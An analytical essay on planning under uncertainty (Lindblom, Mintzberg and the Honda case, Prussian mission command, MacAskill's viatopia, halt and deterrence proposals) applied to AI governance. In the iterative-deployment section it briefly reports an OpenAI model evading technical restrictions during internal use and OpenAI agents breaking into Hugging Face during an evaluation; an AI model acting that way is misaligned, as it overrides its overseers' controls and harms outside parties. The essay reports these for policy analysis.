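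In practice, an official would use the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons. She would compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, judge them mainly by the results of earlier small changes, choose one, and expect to return to the problem later. The University of Utah's notes, *"Muddling Through"?*, point out that with this method people choose their values and their policies together. An official who can't say in general how much unemployment she would accept for lower inflation may still know which of two budgets she prefers.

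Lindblom's test of a good policy is whether people agree on the policy itself, even if they want it for different reasons. This is useful for AI, where people disagree about end states. Someone who fears a takeover by AI and someone who fears concentrated power could both support a rule that companies must report serious accidents. But an official who compares only small changes will miss harms far from present experience. Lindblom relied on other agencies and interest groups to defend whatever the official neglected, but few groups lobby for people whom a future system might harm.

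The philosopher Karl Popper gave a political reason for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A "utopian" engineer starts from a blueprint of the ideal society, while a "piecemeal" engineer looks for the most urgent evils and reforms one institution at a time. Popper thought people could agree on existing evils more easily than on an ideal, and could repair a small reform that went wrong. MacAskill objects in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that the piecemeal approach gives people no way to set priorities when AI brings many huge problems at once.

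### Honda in America

The best-known evidence for emergent strategy comes from the motorcycle industry. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group explained to the British government how Japanese companies had beaten British manufacturers. In its account, Honda lowered its costs by building small motorcycles in huge numbers for its home market, used that advantage to enter the United States with cheap small models, and later moved up to larger ones.

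Richard Pascale, a business school professor, published a very different account in 1984 after interviewing the Honda executives who had run the American operation. They said they had no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in America. They arrived in 1959 with little cash and expected their larger motorcycles to sell best. Mr Honda was especially confident about these because the handlebars looked like the Buddha's eyebrows. Within a year the larger machines were breaking down because Americans rode them farther and faster than the Japanese did. The staff had been running errands in Los Angeles on their 50cc Super Cubs, which attracted attention, and when the larger machines failed they began selling those instead.

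Honda's forecast was badly wrong by either account. Yu reports in *The Revolutionary Approach Honda Took to Rise Above Competition* that the company expected the American market to grow by 5 per cent a year. It grew by 16 per cent a year until 1975, largely thanks to the Super Cub. Over 16 years, a market growing at 5 per cent a year would roughly double, while one growing at 16 per cent would become more than ten times as large.

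The dispute over what the case shows has lasted decades, and Mintzberg gathered several contributions to it in *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (1996). Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, said its purpose was to help managers decide what to do next, rather than to record how Honda's managers had thought. Mintzberg replied that a false history misleads managers into thinking they should stay in the office and analyse competitors. He also distinguished random experiments from putting oneself in a position to be surprised by the market.

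The economist John Kay (2004) believes neither version entirely. He thinks the consultants were right about Honda's skill in production and Pascale was right about the human factors, though he suspects the executives were laughing when they told the story about the Buddha. He thinks nobody can separate luck from design in Honda's success, even in hindsight. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) returned to the evidence and emphasised precedent. Honda had already sold small engines through bicycle shops in Japan, so managers who put Super Cubs in American sporting goods shops could draw on an approach that had worked.

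Strategy theorists have used Honda to support opposing theories, which led Mair, in *Learning from Japan?*, to check whether their picture of the company was accurate. Even if Pascale's account is correct, it describes one success, and business schools write few case studies about companies that entered a market without a plan, tried several things and went bankrupt.

### Ansoff's objection

Igor Ansoff, whose book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) helped establish formal planning in business, became Mintzberg's best-known opponent. According to Puyt (2026), in *Perspectives in Strategy*, Mintzberg told an interviewer that as a doctoral student he had hoped to generalise Ansoff's model and study planning inside a company. By 1990 Mintzberg was attacking the "design school", which held that leaders should first work out a strategy by analysis and then have others carry it out. He argued that a company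 can't know its strengths until it has tested them, and that separating thought from action stops people from learning.

Ansoff (1991), in *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'*, replied that Mintzberg's argument was methodologically unsound and contradicted by how companies behaved. He objected that Mintzberg's claims about emergent learning were hard to test, and that trial and error takes too long when conditions change fast. He accepted that Mintzberg's approach suited organisations whose surroundings change in small steps, and more slowly than the organisation can respond.

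Mintzberg replied the same year in "Learning 1, Planning 0", using Honda as his main example. Honda's case only partly answers the complaint about speed. The company changed direction within about a year, which was fast enough because the American market would still be there. The case doesn't answer the complaint about testability, because if people never state a goal, no one can show that they missed it, and almost any success can be described afterwards as learning.

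Mintzberg held to his view in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, arguing that no technique can create a strategy because analysis does not produce synthesis. He thought planners should work out the consequences of strategies that managers have already found. Mintzberg reports in *Mike—you should have been here yesterday* that the economist Michael Porter rejected the premise that companies should experiment and let a strategy emerge. But Mintzberg and Waters thought organisations need both deliberate control and learning, in proportions that depend on how well leaders understand their situation.

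### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's safety doctrine, iterative deployment, resembles emergent strategy. The company releases a system, observes how people use and misuse it, adjusts the safeguards, and applies the lessons to the next system. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote, "Instead of working backward from hypothetical end states, we move forward taking incremental steps".

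The argument depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, people could prepare only by practicing exaggerated caution with weak systems. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one about the next, though it admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

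In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the document strong given its assumptions but disputed several of them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to its account of the company's history, saying that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the document tilted the company towards releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. As with Honda, people who were there disagree about what the strategy was.

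OpenAI gave an example of the method in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It let some staff use a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model got around technical restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since. These lessons did not prevent another failure in July, the month the post appeared, when other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

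Iterative deployment is closest to what Mintzberg and Waters call a process strategy, since leaders deliberately choose the procedure and let experience decide much of the content. By November 2026 the procedure began well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and guarding against misuse after release. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, still argued that exposing AI to real conditions was the only known way to make it safe, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake.

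### Priorities that follow events

AI developers' safety priorities may form mainly in reaction to events. Altman said in September 2026 that earlier company frameworks had concentrated on the risks of deploying finished models. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a step is safe, before some training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. After the July incident, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Dario Amodei, who heads its rival Anthropic, cited the same incident as one reason to slow AI development.

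However, OpenAI's 2025 post had already listed the danger that AI might undermine human control, and had promised to act before risks fully materialised. The incident therefore changed how many people worked on the concern and how soon, but did not introduce it. At least at this one company, events seem to have affected the budget more than they affected the list of concerns. A claim about the whole field would need similar evidence from other developers and from governments.

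### What learning from errors requires

Popper's small reforms are safe only if people survive the mistakes. Altman accepts a version of this limit. He told Politico that the world should accept some harm in return for the benefits of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He made an exception for truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*. But a developer has to know in advance whether the next system could make a catastrophic mistake, and experience with weaker systems may not reveal that.

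A limited trial also provides little evidence about rare failures. If a company runs a model in 1,000 long sessions and sees no serious failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If customers then run a million similar sessions, as many as 3,000 serious failures would be consistent with the trial. This is tolerable if a serious failure means a deleted database. If one of those 3,000 failures could cause a disaster, the company would need a far larger trial, and the trial itself would be dangerous.

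Learning also needs feedback. Honda got it when customers brought back their broken motorcycles, but an AI system may cause harm that nobody traces to it, or the company that finds a failure may keep quiet. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI hid information about the July incident, which OpenAI disputes. Altman has called AI accidents unavoidable and proposed public reporting modelled on aviation, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026). Such a system would let developers learn from each other's failures, which iterative deployment inside a single company can't do.

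Someone must also be able to change course. Honda could switch to the Super Cub cheaply because it already had the machines in stock. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). So a leading developer can stop, at least for a while, but it loses more ground if its rivals carry on.

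### Patterns that nobody chose

Competition can also produce a pattern that every participant dislikes. Suppose two laboratories each choose between releasing models quickly and testing them thoroughly first. Each scores 3 if both test and 2 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it scores 4 and its rival scores 1. Each laboratory scores one point more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and score 2, although both would prefer 3.

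For each laboratory, years of fast releases are closer to what Mintzberg and Waters call an imposed strategy, though an observer might call them the industry's strategy. Better learning inside either company would not end the pattern, because experience would keep confirming that a company loses by slowing down alone. An accident could change the result if the company responsible bore the losses. If hurrying brought an average loss of more than one point from lawsuits, lost customers and forced pauses, both laboratories would do better to test thoroughly. Where the harm falls mostly on outsiders, the incentive to hurry remains.

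Altman described something similar in November, when he said that he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, and that a race "in the fog of war" was bad. Later that month an OpenAI essay proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each new capability threshold. Developers could revise the limits as their confidence in safety methods grew, and cautious laboratories would no longer be at a disadvantage.

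The proposal resembles an umbrella strategy for the whole industry, in which developers can experiment freely within agreed limits. It also moves OpenAI somewhat closer to the planners whose method it had rejected. The company still doesn't describe a final world in detail, but it now sets the condition that people stay in control, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give that up.

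## Fixed intent with adaptive execution

OpenAI's proposal of shared limits with freedom inside them resembles mission command, a practice in some armies where a commander sets an operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Similarly, MacAskill thinks humanity should aim for a society that can choose its future well, without deciding now what that future should be.

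### From Prussia to the US Army

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, the reformers who rebuilt it came to think that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted a method called Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), he thought that no plan could reach with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. A commander should therefore state the main objective and each unit's mission, and leave the tactics to subordinates. A commander who kept intervening would take over their work and soon have more than he could do. The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888.

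The method required officers who would disobey an order that no longer made sense. Stewart's *Mission Command* (2009) retells how a Prussian major made a tactical error by following his superior's instructions. The major told Prince Frederick Charles that he had learned to treat a superior's order as if it came from the king. The prince replied that the king had promoted him because he believed the major would know when not to obey.

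American generals sometimes worked this way long before their army had a doctrine for it. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army, push as far as possible into enemy territory and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the plan to Sherman and asked only to see it. Sherman showed in his reply that he understood the wider purpose by promising to keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant.

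The US Army added the commander's intent to its main operations manual in 1982. Under the 2019 doctrine, commanders write this statement themselves and keep it to a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. It can include:

- the broader purpose of the operation, and how it serves the higher commander's aims;
- the key tasks that the force as a whole must carry out, such as holding a piece of ground;
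- the end state, meaning the conditions that should exist among the commander's own forces, the enemy and civilians when the operation ends.

Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge so that its division can cross a river by dawn. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the order is useless, but a captain who knows its purpose can look for a place to ford the river.

The commander delegates the choice of means and, within limits, the authority to depart from the order. A captain who wants to depart from it should report first if there is time. If there isn't, he should consider whether his action serves the intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. The commander remains responsible for the captain's actions.

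### The conditions it needs

The US Army lists seven principles of mission command. Three have already been described: the commander's intent, orders that state results instead of methods, and initiative within the intent. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a willingness to accept risk. Soldiers build trust and understanding slowly, by training together and learning the same doctrine and vocabulary. They also have to believe their commander will support them if they make a mistake in good faith.

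Commanders are supposed to adjust their control to the situation. They need tight control when several units must act at the same moment, as in landing troops by helicopter, and can loosen it when units pursue a retreating enemy. They also consider how risky the operation is, how clear its legal and ethical limits are, and how much the people involved trust and understand one another.

Too little control can lead to poor coordination. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli commander Moshe Dayan gave his brigades objectives and left them almost entirely alone. At one point a brigade stood by while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that the brigade commanders had failed to coordinate their movements.

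Soldiers may also doubt that their superiors are sincere about mission command. General Townsend, then head of US Army training, said many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere", Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported. Some saw a large gap between the principle and what their commanders did. Part of the confusion came from the Army's use of the same term for a philosophy, a set of military tasks and the computer systems that supported them, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The 2019 edition of the doctrine limits the term to the approach to command.

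### Whether subordinates understand the intent

Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer who taught at West Point, published a test of the method in 2000. He gave four battalion commanders an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. Each had a week to write his battalion's order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief him.

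An investigator next wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, they completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders answered separately, and he judged whether their answers matched what he expected.

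This produced 32 cases, and the battalion commanders found a match in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. The researchers later discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right answer by accident. In the other three, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted his subordinate's because it was "along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the 32 cases.

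Company commanders who had worked longer for the same superior did not seem to do better, although their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. Those who matched their superior's decision referred to his intent statement and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally did not mention the statement, and some kept to their assigned mission after events had made it pointless.

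Stewart thinks Shattuck asked the wrong question. An intent statement can mark out a range of acceptable actions, as British doctrine seems to assume, or it can guide subordinates towards the one solution the commander has in mind. Shattuck tested the second use. If intent is meant to set a range, the three decisions "along the right lines" should also count as successes, which brings the total to 14 of the 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 mismatches might count too, but nobody checked. The study also had no group working under detailed orders, so it cannot show whether such orders would have worked better once the plan had failed. It is still fair evidence, from a small sample, that commanders cannot assume their subordinates have understood a written intent.

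One reason may be that commanders leave out the purpose. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from American field exercises and found that only eight mentioned the goals of higher levels of command. More than a third of the text described the plan, which subordinates could read elsewhere in the order and which would be of little help once it had failed. Klein suggested that the exercises might partly explain these results, because they included no activity by higher headquarters.

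### North-star goals in organisations

Civilian organisations often call a lasting aim of this kind a north star. Leaders keep it fixed for years, while teams start and drop projects according to whether those projects serve it. A hospital's north star might be that patients recover and stay well. To pursue it, one ward might hire more nurses, while another changes how it prepares people to go home.

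Managers find it hard to check progress towards such a broad aim, so they usually choose a number to stand for it. The hospital might track the share of patients who leave within five days, and staff could then improve the figure by sending people home too early. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which describes how a measure tends to stop tracking an aim once people are under pressure to improve it.

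The same could happen to an AI developer that wants its models never to help criminals. Suppose it measures progress with 1,000 harmful requests, and its model refuses 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of similar requests from real users. If the team trains on the test requests, the model might refuse 99 per cent of those but still only 90 per cent of the real ones. The managers would think that one harmful request in 100 gets through, when the true figure is one in ten.

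A commander who judges by intent can avoid some of this gaming, since he can accept an answer he did not expect or reject one that follows the words of the order but defeats its purpose. But outsiders find such judgements hard to check. An AI company could describe almost any decision as serving its mission, and a regulator would have no figure to dispute the claim with. Organisations therefore have reason to state the aim in words and also keep measures, changing them when people learn to game them.

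### Viatopia

MacAskill wrote in January 2026 that "We need a north star, but we have none". He thinks almost nobody has set out a positive vision for the development of superintelligence. AI company leaders talk about curing diseases and creating wealth, but he does not think a list of benefits explains how a transformed society should work.

He proposes aiming for viatopia, which he defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place". A teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life but can still see that a good education will leave her more choices. Similarly, people may be able to tell what would put humanity in a good position without knowing what it should ultimately do.

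MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim straight for it. He objects that earlier generations were just as confident about their ideals, many of which now look terrible, and that our descendants will probably think the same of ours. Protopians (the term comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly) solve the most urgent problems one at a time, like Popper's piecemeal engineers. MacAskill compares them to hill-climbing algorithms, which always take the next step upwards and so may never reach a higher hill across a valley.

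To describe a viatopia, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer:

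- A wide variety of futures stay possible, which he calls preserving optionality.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time in public debate.
- Decision-making processes help people achieve what they value.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

One version of a viatopia is the long reflection, an idea MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. In it, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good future would be before committing to one. MacAskill no longer assumes that this would take long, because superintelligent systems could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. Writing for Forethought in November 2026, Stefan Torges questioned how long the reflection would take, arguing that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If people have to live with new ideas before they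 can judge them, faster machines may not shorten the process much.

A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

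The threshold permits a lot of risk. If a best feasible outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a society with an even chance of each has an expected value of 50 and qualifies. Convergence Analysis, which wants the risk of catastrophe to be negligible, would reject such a society. MacAskill's own list also includes very low risk, and his alternative definition, for people who don't think value can be scored this way, requires a very low chance of an astronomically bad outcome. Planners would do better to use the list, because nobody can measure whether a society's expected value has reached 50.

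*Why Viatopia is Important*, an online essay, cites MacAskill's idea as a state of the world in which society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". A society with that ability might still choose badly, whereas one that is on track will probably choose well. A definition based on ability requires only good institutions, while one based on being on track also requires a judgement about where those institutions will lead.

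*How to make the future better* sets out measures that would suit either version, such as buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it.

MacAskill has since told Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that the main open questions include how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have a share, and when people should make the major decisions. He compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention, whose delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. The comparison also shows the danger, because the delegates protected the slave trade for twenty years, and the people it harmed most had no seat at the convention. Forethought's other posts that year covered world government, "grand deals" about the future and whether liberal democracy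 can survive AGI (*Sitemap*, 2026).

One reader asked for a case in which viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both would work on things like catastrophic risk. A possible answer is a company offering to cure many diseases quickly in return for permanent control over advanced AI. A protopian who looked only at the most urgent problem might accept, while a viatopian would refuse because nobody could take that control back. The same reader thought competitive markets with good taxes might be a good enough viatopia. A second reader replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with one person living in luxury and eight billion in misery. The first reader accepted that the plan would have to include redistribution.

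### Which options to keep open

Viatopia brings end-state planners and adaptive planners closer by giving both a fixed aim. End-state planners can work back from it, and adaptive planners can pursue it by many routes without settling the final shape of society. But most of their dispute reappears when they have to choose between measures, because nearly every important measure keeps some options open and closes others.

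Suppose that a government can put all advanced AI development into one guarded project or let several developers continue. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Good future | Permanent rule by a small group | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guarded project | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Several developers | 75% | 5% | 20% |

If a good future scores 100 and extinction 0, the ranking of the single project and several developers depends on the score for permanent rule by a small group. At 10 points, the expected scores are 72.5 for the single project and 75.5 for several developers. At 50 points, they are 82.5 and 77.5. The two measures tie at 25 points. Both are above MacAskill's threshold of 50 whichever score the government uses, so officials cannot choose between them using his definition or the advice to keep options open. They would have to agree on how bad it would be to live under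 a small group for ever, and disagreement over values of this kind is what makes uncertainty deep.

MacAskill told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and the people who win total power tend to be unusually bad. Rulers without equals also hear less criticism. He acknowledged that many people who worry about existential risk prefer a few powerful actors, since each additional actor might cause a catastrophe.

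He also supports a compromise, in which several democracies build superintelligence together. Any one of them might become authoritarian, but probably not all of them would. If each of five countries had a 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, and the chances were independent, all five would do so in about one case in 3,000. However, a majority would do so in about 6 per cent of cases, which might be enough to control the project. The chances would be higher if AI itself weakened democracy, because it would affect all five at once.

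A defender of viatopia can reply that planners should first close the options they can reopen later. A government can lift a moratorium, whereas extinction is permanent. This rule settles some cases, but even a moratorium can have permanent effects. People who die of a disease that AI would have cured do not benefit when the moratorium ends, and an agency with the power to enforce a worldwide ban might refuse to give up that power.

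The defender can also say that an incomplete ranking is still useful. Better protection against model theft and prompt reporting of accidents rule out hardly any options that people would want, so planners can adopt them without agreeing on the rest of the ranking. That is true, but supporters of robust strategies would recommend the same measures without mentioning viatopia.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter wanted to go further and keep society permanently open to revision, so that it never commits to a final vision that might prove too narrow. That would guard against a mistaken choice at the end of the reflection. But some good futures may require a lasting commitment, such as a promise that nobody will ever enslave conscious AIs, and a society that kept every option open could not make one.

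### Rivals without a commander

Mission command works inside an organisation whose members have accepted a commander who can train them, give them resources and remove them. The companies and states that develop AI have no such commander, and each can decide that its own victory is the best route to a good future. Another reader of MacAskill's essay complained about its ambiguous "we", and thought that if people could agree on where to go, they would have done so already.

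Armies have met a mild form of this problem in coalitions. Stewart quotes a general with long experience of multinational command, who warned that using mission command with people who do not understand it, or feel uneasy with it, is likely to produce chaos. Coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders. If allies who share an enemy find it hard to act on a common intent, rival AI developers will probably find it harder. The Army's own considerations also weigh against using mission command among rivals, since trust is low, the risks are high and the legal limits are unclear. A short statement of purpose would need to come with detailed rules and inspectors, which would bring back much of the planning that mission command was meant to avoid.

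A shared aim could still help people negotiate those rules. Charbel Raphael, replying to MacAskill online, proposed viatopia as a shared culture alongside local experiments and a budget for urgent problems. He thought the shared culture would be the hardest part, because common values usually come from history rather than design, but he cited the United Nations Charter as a case of countries aligning without becoming uniform. The Charter is a mixed precedent, because it gave states a common language for condemning wars of conquest, but some signatories have fought such wars anyway.

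The researcher Eric Drexler makes a more hopeful argument, summarised by MacAskill. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that everyone would get vastly more of what they want by cooperating. For most people, securing this abundance matters far more than getting a larger share of it. If governments believed this, they would have little reason to race, and they might keep to a common intent without a commander.

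The argument is strongest for goods that one country can enjoy without taking them from another, such as cures for disease. It is weaker for military security, where one state's advantage endangers another. A government that expects a rival to use superintelligence to disarm it cannot count on receiving any share. It would need a guarantee it could check for itself, such as inspections of the rival's data centres, before it had good reason to slow down.

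## The case for a bold bet on one outcome

Adaptive plans, robust strategies and viatopia all give up some of the best case to do acceptably in many futures. Supporters of a bold bet think this is a mistake when half-finished work is worth nothing, because a planner who spreads her effort may then guarantee that she fails.

### When spreading effort cannot succeed

Suppose a funder needs 10 points of progress to reach her goal. She can spread her budget over several approaches, which will certainly bring 6 points. Or she can put it all into one approach, which has a 0.2 probability of bringing 12 points and otherwise brings nothing.

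| | Spread | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 6 | 2.4 |
| Chance of reaching 10 points | 0% | 20% |

The spread has the higher expected score but never succeeds. A funder who maximised expected points would choose it because she would be counting points that do her no good. The bet causes no regret, since the spread also fails in every future where the bet fails.

The answer changes if partial progress is worth something. If success is worth 100, the bet is worth 20 on average, so the funder should spread if 6 points are worth more than 20, a fifth of the value of success. If the benefit rises in proportion to the points up to 10, 6 points are worth 60, and the spread is worth three times as much as the bet.

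The case for betting on an AI measure therefore depends on how useful the measure is if it is only partly carried out. A ban on superintelligence that leaves out one leading state might do little except put that state ahead. By contrast, security that protects AI models from criminals but not from foreign intelligence services still prevents some thefts.

### Commitment in business

The economist Pankaj Ghemawat argued in *Commitment* (1991) that companies keep to their strategies because they invest in things that are slow to build and hard to resell, such as specialised factories. The same features stop rivals from copying a successful company quickly. A commitment can also deter rivals, since a company that has already built a large plant gives others a reason to stay out of its market. In AI, however, a commitment to build superintelligence, like an announced plan for the AI Leviathan,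 could provoke rivals instead.

In *The Strategy Paradox* (2007), the consultant Michael Raynor argued that the strategies with the best chance of great success also have the best chance of complete failure, because both come from committing heavily to a guess about the future. Sony designed its Betamax video recorder mainly for people who wanted to record television programmes. Betamax lost to VHS, whose longer tapes suited film rental, a business that barely existed when Sony made its choice. As with Honda, studying only the winners would make heavy commitment look better than it is.

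### Playing to your outs

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, think humanity is likely to fail. Yudkowsky proposed that they at least try to "die with dignity". Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that they should think like good players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. If only four of the 40 cards in her deck can save her, she should play as though she will draw one of them. This may weaken her position if she draws any other card, but she would lose then anyway.

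Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy, but that his own version would keep people more motivated. He also warned against planning around one unlikely scheme. Real life doesn't have a fixed set of ways to win, as a card game does, so playing to your outs may mostly mean looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment methods or finding talented researchers.

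The advice depends on correctly judging that ordinary play will lose. Suppose the funder in the earlier example is unsure how much progress she needs, and there is a probability *q* that 5 points would be enough. The spread succeeds with probability *q* and the bet still succeeds with probability 0.2, so she should bet only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the spread will fall short. Few people can be that sure about a technology as new as advanced AI.

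A failed bet can also do harm. Suppose humanity has a 30 per cent chance of a good outcome without the bet. A bet that secures a good outcome one time in five, and does no harm when it fails, raises the chance to 44 per cent. But if failure cuts the remaining chance from 30 per cent to 10, the overall chance falls to 28 per cent, which is worse than not betting. A government that starts a war in a desperate attempt to stop a rival's AI project would be making a bet that does harm if it fails.

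### A bet on a worldwide halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. They belong to the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each:

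| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
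| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to disrupt it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Their halt resembles the moratorium that Convergence Analysis considered, and could last decades. Barnett and Scher accept that governments do not want this yet, so they mainly ask them to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. It could have several settings, such as a short pause or a ban on certain kinds of AI work. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, so the immediate proposal preserves a choice more than it bets on one outcome. The Off Switch would also help against terrorists and model theft.

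They are betting that the other routes are too dangerous to rely on, and an appendix sets out their assumptions. A halt has to be politically possible and technically enforceable. Alignment has to be hard enough that nobody wins a race, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would cause extinction whether America or China built it. Defensive technology has to be too weak to protect people from AI-enabled attacks, especially biological ones. They also assume that AI will go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than a decade. If alignment turned out to be easy, much of the case for a halt would disappear, although the Off Switch would still have its other uses.

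The ratings apply to each scenario as described, so the halt's low scores assume that governments have agreed to it and can enforce it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the scores don't include the risk that the attempt fails. If a campaign for a halt failed and companies carried on as before, the world would be in the Light-Touch scenario, which has two high ratings, though it might well have been there without the campaign. An unsuccessful campaign would mainly waste money and political attention, which makes it a much safer bet than an unsuccessful race.

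### A bet on deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and because each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They also reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

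Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable rivals' most threatening AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them, so rivals have a reason to act in either case. They could start by spying on the project and secretly tampering with its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that deterrence is already the default, and that states only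 have to recognise it.

They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. States could build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear which actions would provoke which response. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. Governments would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and make more chips at home, which would be useful even if deterrence failed. The standoff is meant to be temporary. Once tensions ease, states could slowly develop superintelligence together and share its benefits.

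The main weakness is that deterrence depends on rivals seeing a dangerous project early enough to stop it. Barnett and Scher compare the time this takes with the "breakout time" a country would need to secretly pass the permitted level of AI. If rivals need eight months to find and disable a project that can pass that level in six, their threat does little to deter it. When they wrote, training the most advanced models took many thousands of chips, which made projects fairly visible, but a small amount of extra training on an existing model could be much harder to detect. Each project would also need security that kept terrorists from stealing its models but still let rival governments spy on it. Repeated attacks might stop working as the victims fixed their weaknesses.

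Barnett and Scher add that countries might build a misaligned superintelligence for economic reasons even if they no longer feared domination. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that rivals would also sabotage a project they thought was reckless. This works only if the rivals recognise the danger and are not taking the same risk themselves.

The two proposals have more in common than each side's criticism of the other's approach suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues think that inspections and a joint off-switch would make deterrence more stable. Barnett and Scher point out that a sabotage regime with enough monitoring would come to resemble their own Off Switch.

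### Drexler's case against betting on victory

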